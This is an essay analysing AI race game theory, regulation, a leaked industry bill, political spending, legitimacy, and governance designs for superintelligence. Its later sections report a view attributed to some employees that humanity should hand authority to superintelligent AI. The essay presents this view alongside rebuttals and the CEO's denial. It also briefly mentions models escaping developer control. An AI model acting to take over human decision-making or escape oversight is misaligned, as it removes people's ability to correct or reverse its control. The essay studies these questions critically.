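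If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at s = 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1. With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose s = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. Halving the five teams' enmity would lower that chance to 20%.

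In the model, information can make the race more dangerous. The values in the table come from the paper's formulas, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful when it is far ahead, but it cuts safety when a rival is close behind. Adding teams also usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

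These results don't rule out inspections that report only whether a rival is keeping a promise, because the dangerous information in the model is about how capable the rival is. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is closer to the dangerous kind, since it could alarm competitors as well as regulators.

### What later work changes

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any time in response to each other, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, but the firms can sustain a pace that keeps AI in step with safety knowledge. At intermediate levels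 of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

This middle range runs from a disaster rate of (1 − g)(α − β) to one of (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. In one example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the disaster rate is 0.9. A leader that slows briefly while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so mistrust alone can sustain a race across a wider range of disaster rates when a firm loses more from its rival's progress.

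Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that hides its newest systems can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, slow detection can also keep both firms racing until disaster strikes. But when trust is moderate, faster detection can prolong the race, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop. Only much faster detection removes the incentive to wait.

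Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize and how much from ignoring the harm to other firms. In the main scenario, three racing firms take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk. If the risk at full speed were 25%, that share would be about 44%.

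Gan took several of these figures from an AI Futures Project scenario and set the strength of competition to produce the assumed speed, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest why safety rules without a speed limit might disappoint. Even if every firm had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. The White House accord does not slow the race in Gan's model either, because each firm still gains as much as before by going faster. One firm's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down in response.

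Gan also finds that the race would end if every firm immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because none of them could get ahead. Real firms publish late and keep much of what they learn secret, and what they do publish also reaches foreign competitors.

People in an experiment behaved partly as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The rival's choices and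 position mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had just made one, other things equal, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks.

The researchers found these patterns only after the effects they had set out to test failed to appear, so someone should repeat the experiment. The experiment also left out the main feature of an AI catastrophe, which is that one player's carelessness endangers others. Still, if people respond more to a rival than to the size of a risk, warnings about danger may do less to slow a race than evidence that the other side has slowed.

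### Two games between developers

Whether that evidence is enough depends on what a firm could gain by cheating. In two invented games, each of two developers chooses to slow down or race. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In July, Axios called the AI firms' position a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, an assurance game, each wants to slow down if the other will. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

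| Developer's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, in either game | 6 | 2 |
| Race, prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 3 |
| Race, prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Race, assurance game | 5 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races gets 8 instead of 6 if its rival slows, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival also races. Both developers therefore race and get 3, although both would get 6 if they slowed. Inspections alone do not help, because a developer gains most from racing when it is certain that its rival has slowed.

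Slowing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the average penalty for racing exceeds 2. A penalty just above 2 would be enough if inspectors caught every racer. If they miss some, the penalty has to be higher, and a penalty of 3 works only if they catch more than two racers in three.

In the assurance game, racing alone yields only 5, perhaps because it might cause a disaster. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are now both stable. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing yields 6p + 2(1 − p) on average and racing yields 5p + 3(1 − p), so slowing is better whenever p is above one half. Verification may be enough to get both sides to slow, because it can raise p without threatening anyone.

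States matter most in the prisoner's dilemma, because they can impose a penalty that a firm cannot avoid by finding another supplier or investor. NGOs can find the evidence needed to impose it, but bad publicity alone would rarely deter a firm. In the assurance game, NGO evaluators with access to both firms might be able to start a slowdown. States could help by guaranteeing that access and letting rivals coordinate despite competition law. However, a false report that one firm was racing could make the other race too.

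An investor's role depends on what it owns. If it holds equal stakes in both developers in the prisoner's dilemma, it cares about their combined payoff, which is 12 if both slow, 10 if one races and 6 if both race. It would want both to slow and could make its funding conditional on that, though the firms might find other investors. Amazon has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also rents out computing power, so a race brings it customers. In the assurance game, investors would need much less leverage and could simply ask both firms to admit the same evaluators.

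*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, asked why AI firms need the government's permission to slow down. The answer depends partly on which game the firms are in. If they are in an assurance game and can check on each other, they may need little more than permission to coordinate. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that slows alone cuts its own payoff from 3 to 2 and raises its rival's from 3 to 8, so it needs a rule that binds the rival rather than permission.

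The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei do not show which game the firms are in. Each developer prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race in both games, so an honest chief executive would favour a joint slowdown in either. The games differ in whether a firm would stick to the slowdown once its rival had slowed.

That depends partly on how dangerous the firm thinks racing is. Suppose the payoff of 8 leaves out the risk of disaster. A 25% chance of losing everything would reduce it to 6, the same as the payoff from slowing. A firm that put the risk at 40% would then want to slow if its rival did, while a firm that put it at 10% would still want to race. If the more worried firm knew its rival would race, it would race too. Evidence about the danger can therefore change which game the firms are playing, and NGOs can help provide it.

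The developers can also restrain each other if they expect to play the prisoner's dilemma many times, because each can threaten to race forever once the other cheats. This threat keeps both developing slowly as long as they value the next round at least 40% as much as the present one. But if superintelligence gave the winner a permanent lead, there might be no next round in which to punish it.

### Rivals who want to slow down

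The heads of competing firms found common ground in 2026, when Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support for Amodei's September call for a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Their agreement is good evidence that they want a joint slowdown, but weak evidence that any of them would slow first.

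AI firms also have different interests in how a slowdown works. If every firm must wait equally long between models, the leader keeps its lead, whereas a ceiling on capability lets the others catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing depends on the leader waiting until the follower catches up, after which both advance together. A leading firm may dislike that condition, especially if it thinks it is more careful than the firm behind it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's more detailed proposals in November were poorly received outside Anthropic.

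### United by China, divided over speed

The American government and many AI firms want to stay ahead of China, but they don't all agree on which policy to adopt. In May 2026 Trump dropped a planned order that would have let firms voluntarily submit their best models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had led a last-minute push against it, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Trump said that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way, but on 2 June he signed an order for voluntary reviews.

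Agreeing on a common rival does little to settle how fast to develop AI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a dispute among Trump's allies in the technology industry over whether security concerns outweigh the need to stay ahead of Chinese firms. Sacks warned that restricting access to America's most advanced models could undercut Trump's strategy. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow the field and keep export controls.

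Competition can also make a conflict over trust worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety harder. Officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind would be worse.

Self-interest could instead lead the US and Chinese governments to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state sure of winning may race, but neither side can be sure if nobody knows how much capability superintelligence requires. The argument is plausible, though a government could misjudge its chances, and a pause also requires each side to believe that the other has stopped. In a more modest step, the White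 House moved in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

A conflict over who should have power over AI firms became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

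Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have had to persuade a federal court first. In the earlier example of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, Anthropic might have argued that the harm was foreseeable but not imminent, because a terrorist would need months to use the model's advice.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act introduced in July. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators, but it would have had to consider how blocking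 a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, but not child-safety laws. The FRONTIER Act did much the same at that point, so the override alone does not show that Anthropic was unusually hostile to regulation. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later, so only Congress could have responded to new dangers.

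A single national rule has advantages, since a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. Its drawbacks depend on what replaces the state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (July 2026) judged Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but harmful on balance as written because of its sweeping override of state laws.

Anthropic had some reason to fear a powerful regulator, because the administration had tried to punish it in February for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Requiring officials to go to court would have protected the company from another such attempt, but it would also have protected a reckless developer. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company focused on protecting itself, though he praises its provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

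Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's existing proposals in legal language, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people who circulate a bill are asking for what it contains, even if they would prefer something better. In December Amodei acknowledged mistakes and said that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That may explain why the draft differs from his later essay, which supports stricter state laws, but it leaves unclear which position the company's lobbyists will defend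 in private.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks has repeatedly accused Amodei of seeking it. According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to act in its favour.

Sacks's most specific complaint is about the leaked bill's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later pointed out that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).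 This is a fair objection to a fixed threshold, because a start-up that now used a tenth as many operations as the threshold would exceed it in under two years if its training runs grew 3.75-fold a year. Congress could raise the threshold over time, although better algorithms may make smaller models dangerous.

Large firms can also cope with rules more easily than small ones. If certification cost $20m a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $67bn, but two-thirds of the revenue of a start-up that makes $30m a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require.

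People who want strong regulation share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's claim that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Sacks, by contrast, told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers should make their own products safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, CBS News, 2026). So critics who agree that Anthropic should not write the rules may want opposite things.

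A firm's actions are useful evidence of its motives only if a sincere firm and a selfish one would act differently. Suppose a sincere firm would support compulsory testing 90% of the time, and a selfish market leader 80% of the time because testing would burden its smaller rivals. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability that a firm is sincere from 50% to only 53% if it supports testing. Suppose instead that Congress offered an amendment that kept the tests but paid small firms' costs. If sincere firms would accept it 70% of the time and selfish ones 20%, acceptance would raise the probability from 50% to 78%.

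The best evidence of a firm's commitment to safety is therefore how it responds when safety conflicts with its own advantage. A leading firm might support a limit that would hold it back more than its rivals, or a firm might keep asking for strict rules after falling behind. What a firm asks for in private should also match what it says in public.

Anthropic's record on these tests is mixed. It lost time that its rivals could use when it postponed a training run, and the stricter state laws and continued liability that Amodei supported would expose the company to more risk. But the confidential bill was weaker than his public statements, and he asked for a slower race while Anthropic was ahead. His November proposals came after the leak had embarrassed the company, so they may reflect conviction, public pressure or both.

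A proposal can also be both sincere and self-interested. In the 1980s the economist Bruce Yandle observed that American bans on Sunday alcohol sales had suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. Within one AI company, safety staff may support a testing rule because they fear an AI-enabled epidemic, while sales staff like the burden it puts on competitors. If the tests would catch a dangerous model, the rule is still worth having. Legislators can remove the company's unnecessary advantage, for example by subsidising small firms' tests, and see whether the company still supports the rule.

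### AI money in elections

AI firms and investors also try to influence who writes the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125m that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation.

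Leading the Future's early backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Brockman later signed the White House accord and joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may support limits only when companies have a large part in setting them. His future donations will be better evidence of his position than the proposal, because they will affect whether Congress has members who would make such limits mandatory.

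NGOs can't easily compete with this spending. American charities cannot legally support or oppose candidates, so many of the groups that test AI models or study their risks must rely on persuading whoever wins. A political group can also influence legislators it never attacks. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on advanced AI, as its first target, and other politicians could see that they might be targeted for sponsoring a similar law.

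Election campaigns funded by AI groups may reveal little about what voters want. In 2024 a group funded by cryptocurrency companies spent heavily on advertisements that rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. If AI groups do the same, a candidate who supports AI regulation could lose because of advertisements about immigration or crime, and Congress might still conclude that regulating AI is unpopular.

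## Who has the right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, and an actor can have great influence, or leverage, without it. For example, an AI firm might pay for misleading advertisements that help a candidate win a seat in Congress. The firm may have influenced the result more than any voter did, but only the candidate gets a vote in Congress.

Responsibility does not give anyone that right either. In the example of the model that could help someone start an epidemic, the firm can and should stop the release, and it needs nobody's permission to do so. But this does not give it the right to decide how much danger everyone else must live with, or how people and superintelligent machines should share the world. Holding back generally requires less authority than exposing strangers to a risk, but it can also do harm. Someone who needs a drug that the model might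 have designed is harmed by the delay, and the longer the delay lasts, the stronger her claim to a say in it.

### Six grounds for a right to decide

People usually defend a right to decide for others on one or more of six grounds: consent from those bound by the decision, a fair procedure, representation in that procedure, accountability to those bound, unusual competence, and a record of good results.

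| Ground | State | AI firm | Investor | NGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Mostly assumed, and only from citizens | From customers and staff | From the fund's clients, at most | From members and donors |
| Fair procedure | Public debate and courts, in a constitutional state | Internal rules that managers can rewrite | Votes in proportion to shares | Whatever its board adopts |
| Representation | Citizens, if elections are free | None | Owners of capital | Rarely elected by those it speaks for |
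| Accountability | Elections and courts | Courts, customers and owners | Clients and regulators | Donors and regulators |
| Competence | Broad, but short of AI experts | Strongest on its own models | Finance | Strong on narrow questions |
| Good results | Mixed | Useful products and some serious incidents | Returns | Useful findings |

An elected government has the best claim of the four to decide, but mainly for its own citizens. The all-affected principle, a widely discussed view in political theory, holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would require a world vote on almost every American law about AI. A more practical version would let a government restrain the firms in its territory on its own, but require other countries' agreement before it lets those firms expose foreigners to grave danger. Congress could then halt a dangerous training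 run without asking Australia, but it would need Australia's agreement to allow a run that gravely endangered Australians.

An unelected government has a weaker claim even at home. China's leaders can point to technical competence and decades of economic growth, but their citizens cannot vote them out. Other governments would still have to negotiate with them, because nobody else can bind Chinese AI firms. A treaty that only limited dangerous AI would protect Chinese citizens even though they had no vote on it. A treaty that let the American and Chinese governments control superintelligence together would be much harder to justify, because Americans could vote out only one of the two governments, and everyone else, including people in China, could vote out neither.

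AI firms base their claim to decide mostly on competence. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders' story that superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Even if they did know best, that would not give them the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon knows far more than her patient but still needs consent to operate. Good results cannot justify the firms' authority either, since nobody can observe them until after the decision, and a failure with superintelligence might be irreversible.

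Shareholders have a right to decide some of a company's affairs because they own it, but ownership does not entitle them to harm others, for example by poisoning a river. An NGO that campaigns for the farmer in the epidemic example may be right about her interests, but it may never have asked her. Investors can contribute to a legitimate decision as owners, and NGOs can contribute evidence about the people affected, but neither has a good claim to make the decision for everyone.

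### Karpf's case against letting AI executives set the pace

In September 2026 the writer Dave Karpf answered Amodei's first essay on pacing with an argument that executives should not be in charge of it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Commercial competition makes the risks of AI worse, as Amodei himself says.
2. Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his firm's interests, and the firm's interests come first. He was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's flotation.
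3. AI firms will therefore propose restraints that suit them, and revise those restraints when they become inconvenient.
4. Outside evaluators cannot prevent this without a government behind them.
5. So governments should set the pace, against the industry's wishes if necessary.

For the fourth step, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, looks at evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn as much from funders with a stake in Anthropic will not be independent, and that those who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts before its collapse in 2001. He proposes strictly enforced liability instead, arguing that AI companies would slow themselves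 down if they had to pay whenever their products hacked a website.

The second step is weaker than it looks. A firm might sincerely want a slower race and still sell shares, because it expects to need the money whether or not its rivals slow down. Anthropic also postponed a training run less than two weeks after going public. Liability suits harms like a hacked website, but it does little to deter a disaster that would cost more than the firm is worth.

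Even a selfless executive would lack a mandate, so the conclusion does not depend on Amodei's motives. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, complains that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, adds that no one voted for machines that replace people, and that no one would if given the chance.

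The best reply, drawn from Amodei's own essays, is that he does not ask for the final word. Two of the three steps in his September plan need governments, and in November he proposed that a public agency should be able to block training and releases. Until a law gives an agency that power, firms can't avoid deciding, because carrying on at full speed is also a decision. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politics to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If legislatures are that slow, a firm that holds back gives them time to catch up. In September Amodei wrote that society "must have a say" and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation.

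This justifies temporary restraint, but it doesn't entitle the firm to decide when that restraint should end. The argument also assumes that governments can't act sooner, but the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with almost no preparation. The obstacle may be a lack of will. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, writes that AI executives say only the government can slow them down, that the government says the market will set the pace, and that both blame the race with China. If each is waiting for someone else to act, the firms continue to decide by default.

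### Whom the public trusts

Karpf would let governments decide, but many people distrust them too. Trust differs from legitimacy, because people can trust a bad ruler or distrust a good one, but polls are still some evidence of what the public would consent to.

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of four points. 19% approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. Among Republicans, only 40% approved. When asked which they prioritised most in AI, 76% of voters chose safety and 12% innovation, with little difference between the parties. But 55% thought Trump put innovation first, and only 13% thought he put safety first.

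Americans who disapprove of Trump's handling of AI don't necessarily prefer his opponents. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), based on a survey from 1 to 5 October, found that Democrats had a small lead on trust to handle AI, but that many Americans trusted neither party or were unsure. Most American voters also don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests, according to Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026).

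People agree more about what should happen than about who should do it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that opinion. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That is a mandate for somebody other than the companies to write the rules, but respondents could have had a federal agency, a panel of scientists or a group like METR in mind.

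Opinion was different before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests, and they reported the results in 2019. University researchers and the US military came top, with about half the public confident in each, and Facebook came last.

American polls also leave out the foreigners whom American decisions affect. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted particular governments to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the EU, but 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, the two governments with the most power over superintelligence.

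In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, would give the public a more direct role. They see the race as an assurance game, but think that evaluators who are engaged by the firms and apply the firms' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI firms and national governments.

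Such an assembly would do well on fair procedure and representation, where AI firms do worst. But if organisers drew 1,000 members at random from the world's population, only about 42 would be American, and the US government might ignore a verdict it disliked. The assembly would also need inspectors and experts, and whoever chose them could influence the result. It would probably work better if it gave authority to a treaty or an agency than if it replaced one.

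### Three designs for building superintelligence

Rules about pace do not determine who should own and run the most advanced AI projects. A national project would put one government in charge, as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. An international project would belong to several governments. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests leaving development to companies, having host governments regulate them, and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

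| | National project | International project | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | One government | A board of member states | Company directors, within the host government's rules |
| Who can stop it | That government | The board | The host government or the directors |
| Main assumption | The government stays democratic | Rival powers agree in time | The host regulates well and respects foreign owners |
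| Who has no voice | Almost all foreigners | Non-members, and citizens whom no member state represents | People without shares, and owners without votes |

The case for a national project depends on an elected government keeping it under democratic control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a start-up should not command superintelligence, and that a government at least has a tested chain of command and constitutional checks. Bostrom replies that secrecy can defeat those checks. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice-president. AI that could automate policing, propaganda and the army might also help a leader escape democratic control. Even if the checks worked perfectly, they would serve only Americans, who make up about 4.2% of the world's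 population.

An international project would represent more people, but it depends on rivals agreeing to it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends copying Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Intelsat's members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the network and their use of it, while in a second body each country had one vote. American dominance declined over time. But the Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, so membership alone would not stop a race. Bostrom also doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its models from spies, or that governments could set it up soon enough. A monopoly would also make any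 flaw in the board's rules more serious, since nobody could turn to a competitor.

Open global investment needs the least change. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction. The host government could still block a product or stop development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. To make that promise credible, Bostrom suggests measures such as data centres that shut down unless enough countries regularly send them a coded signal. Foreign governments could regulate the company's products in their own countries. Rivals who shared in the profits might be less desperate to win the race, though Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own projects.

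Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership around the world scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

The comparison works better for money than for power. The two scores are close, and both indicate extreme inequality. In a national project, an American with no savings would have one vote, the same as a billionaire, but under open investment, someone with $1,000 of shares would have a millionth as many votes as someone with $1bn. Wide ownership may not bring any influence, because founders can keep a majority of the votes, as Anthropic's did when it sold shares to the public. Bostrom's example includes shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes,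 though he says votes should ideally be spread widely too.

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under open investment, but argues that they might have even less under a secret American project, and that a charity or sovereign fund could buy shares on their behalf. This is a good argument that open investment would improve on the likely alternatives, but it does not give the farmer in the epidemic example a right to be heard. She would still depend on the company's host government, which she cannot vote for, to stop a release that could kill her. A treaty could give her own government a say in such releases, and Bostrom notes that his model is compatible with one.

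### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

All three designs leave people in charge, at least at first. Whether they should stay in charge became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical.

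Mills also cited Amodei's February remark that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and a 2024 essay in which he described one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources to people. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often spoken up for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

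Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguished handing government over to AI, which he opposes, from automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios told Newsweek it stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

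The report and the denial can both be true, since some employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. But he thinks that no AI company has a workable plan for staying in control of superintelligence, and that the only clear alternative to a handover is not to build it. If he is right, executives' stated intentions matter less than the systems they are building.

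Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this the "silent consensus", and told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was better than everyone dying. Inevitability is not among the six grounds, and a coup does not become legitimate because the government could not prevent it.

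Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but an AI system that takes on enough of a government's tasks can end up governing without any legislature voting for it. Suppose a ministry lets an AI system settle 10,000 benefit claims a day and keeps 20 officials to review them. If each official can properly check 25 claims a day, they review 500, or one in 20, and the system in effect decides the rest. *The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), argues that some AI systems already hold this kind of power, and that constitutions should limit it as they limit the power of states and companies.

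A legislature that voted to transfer power permanently to AI might be exceeding its authority. John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature cannot transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people gave it the power to make laws, not to make legislators. A permanent transfer would also bind people not yet born. A law that put an AI system in charge for five years would avoid part of this objection, but only if enough people could still run the courts, hospitals and power grids afterwards.

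## One set of principles applied to four actors

The principle that people must be able to reverse a decision to put an AI system in charge would give different actors different jobs. If a legislature put a system in charge for five years, it could write an expiry date into the law, but the AI firm would have to build a system that officials could switch off, and someone independent of both would have to test the switch.

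Bostrom and colleagues expect their own principles to need this kind of adjustment. They write that concrete proposals would probably have to be "relativised to specific actors", because the best way to follow a principle depends on an actor's capacities, resources and political constraints. Actors also have preferences that the vector field leaves out, and they are unlikely to accept a proposal that ignores those preferences.

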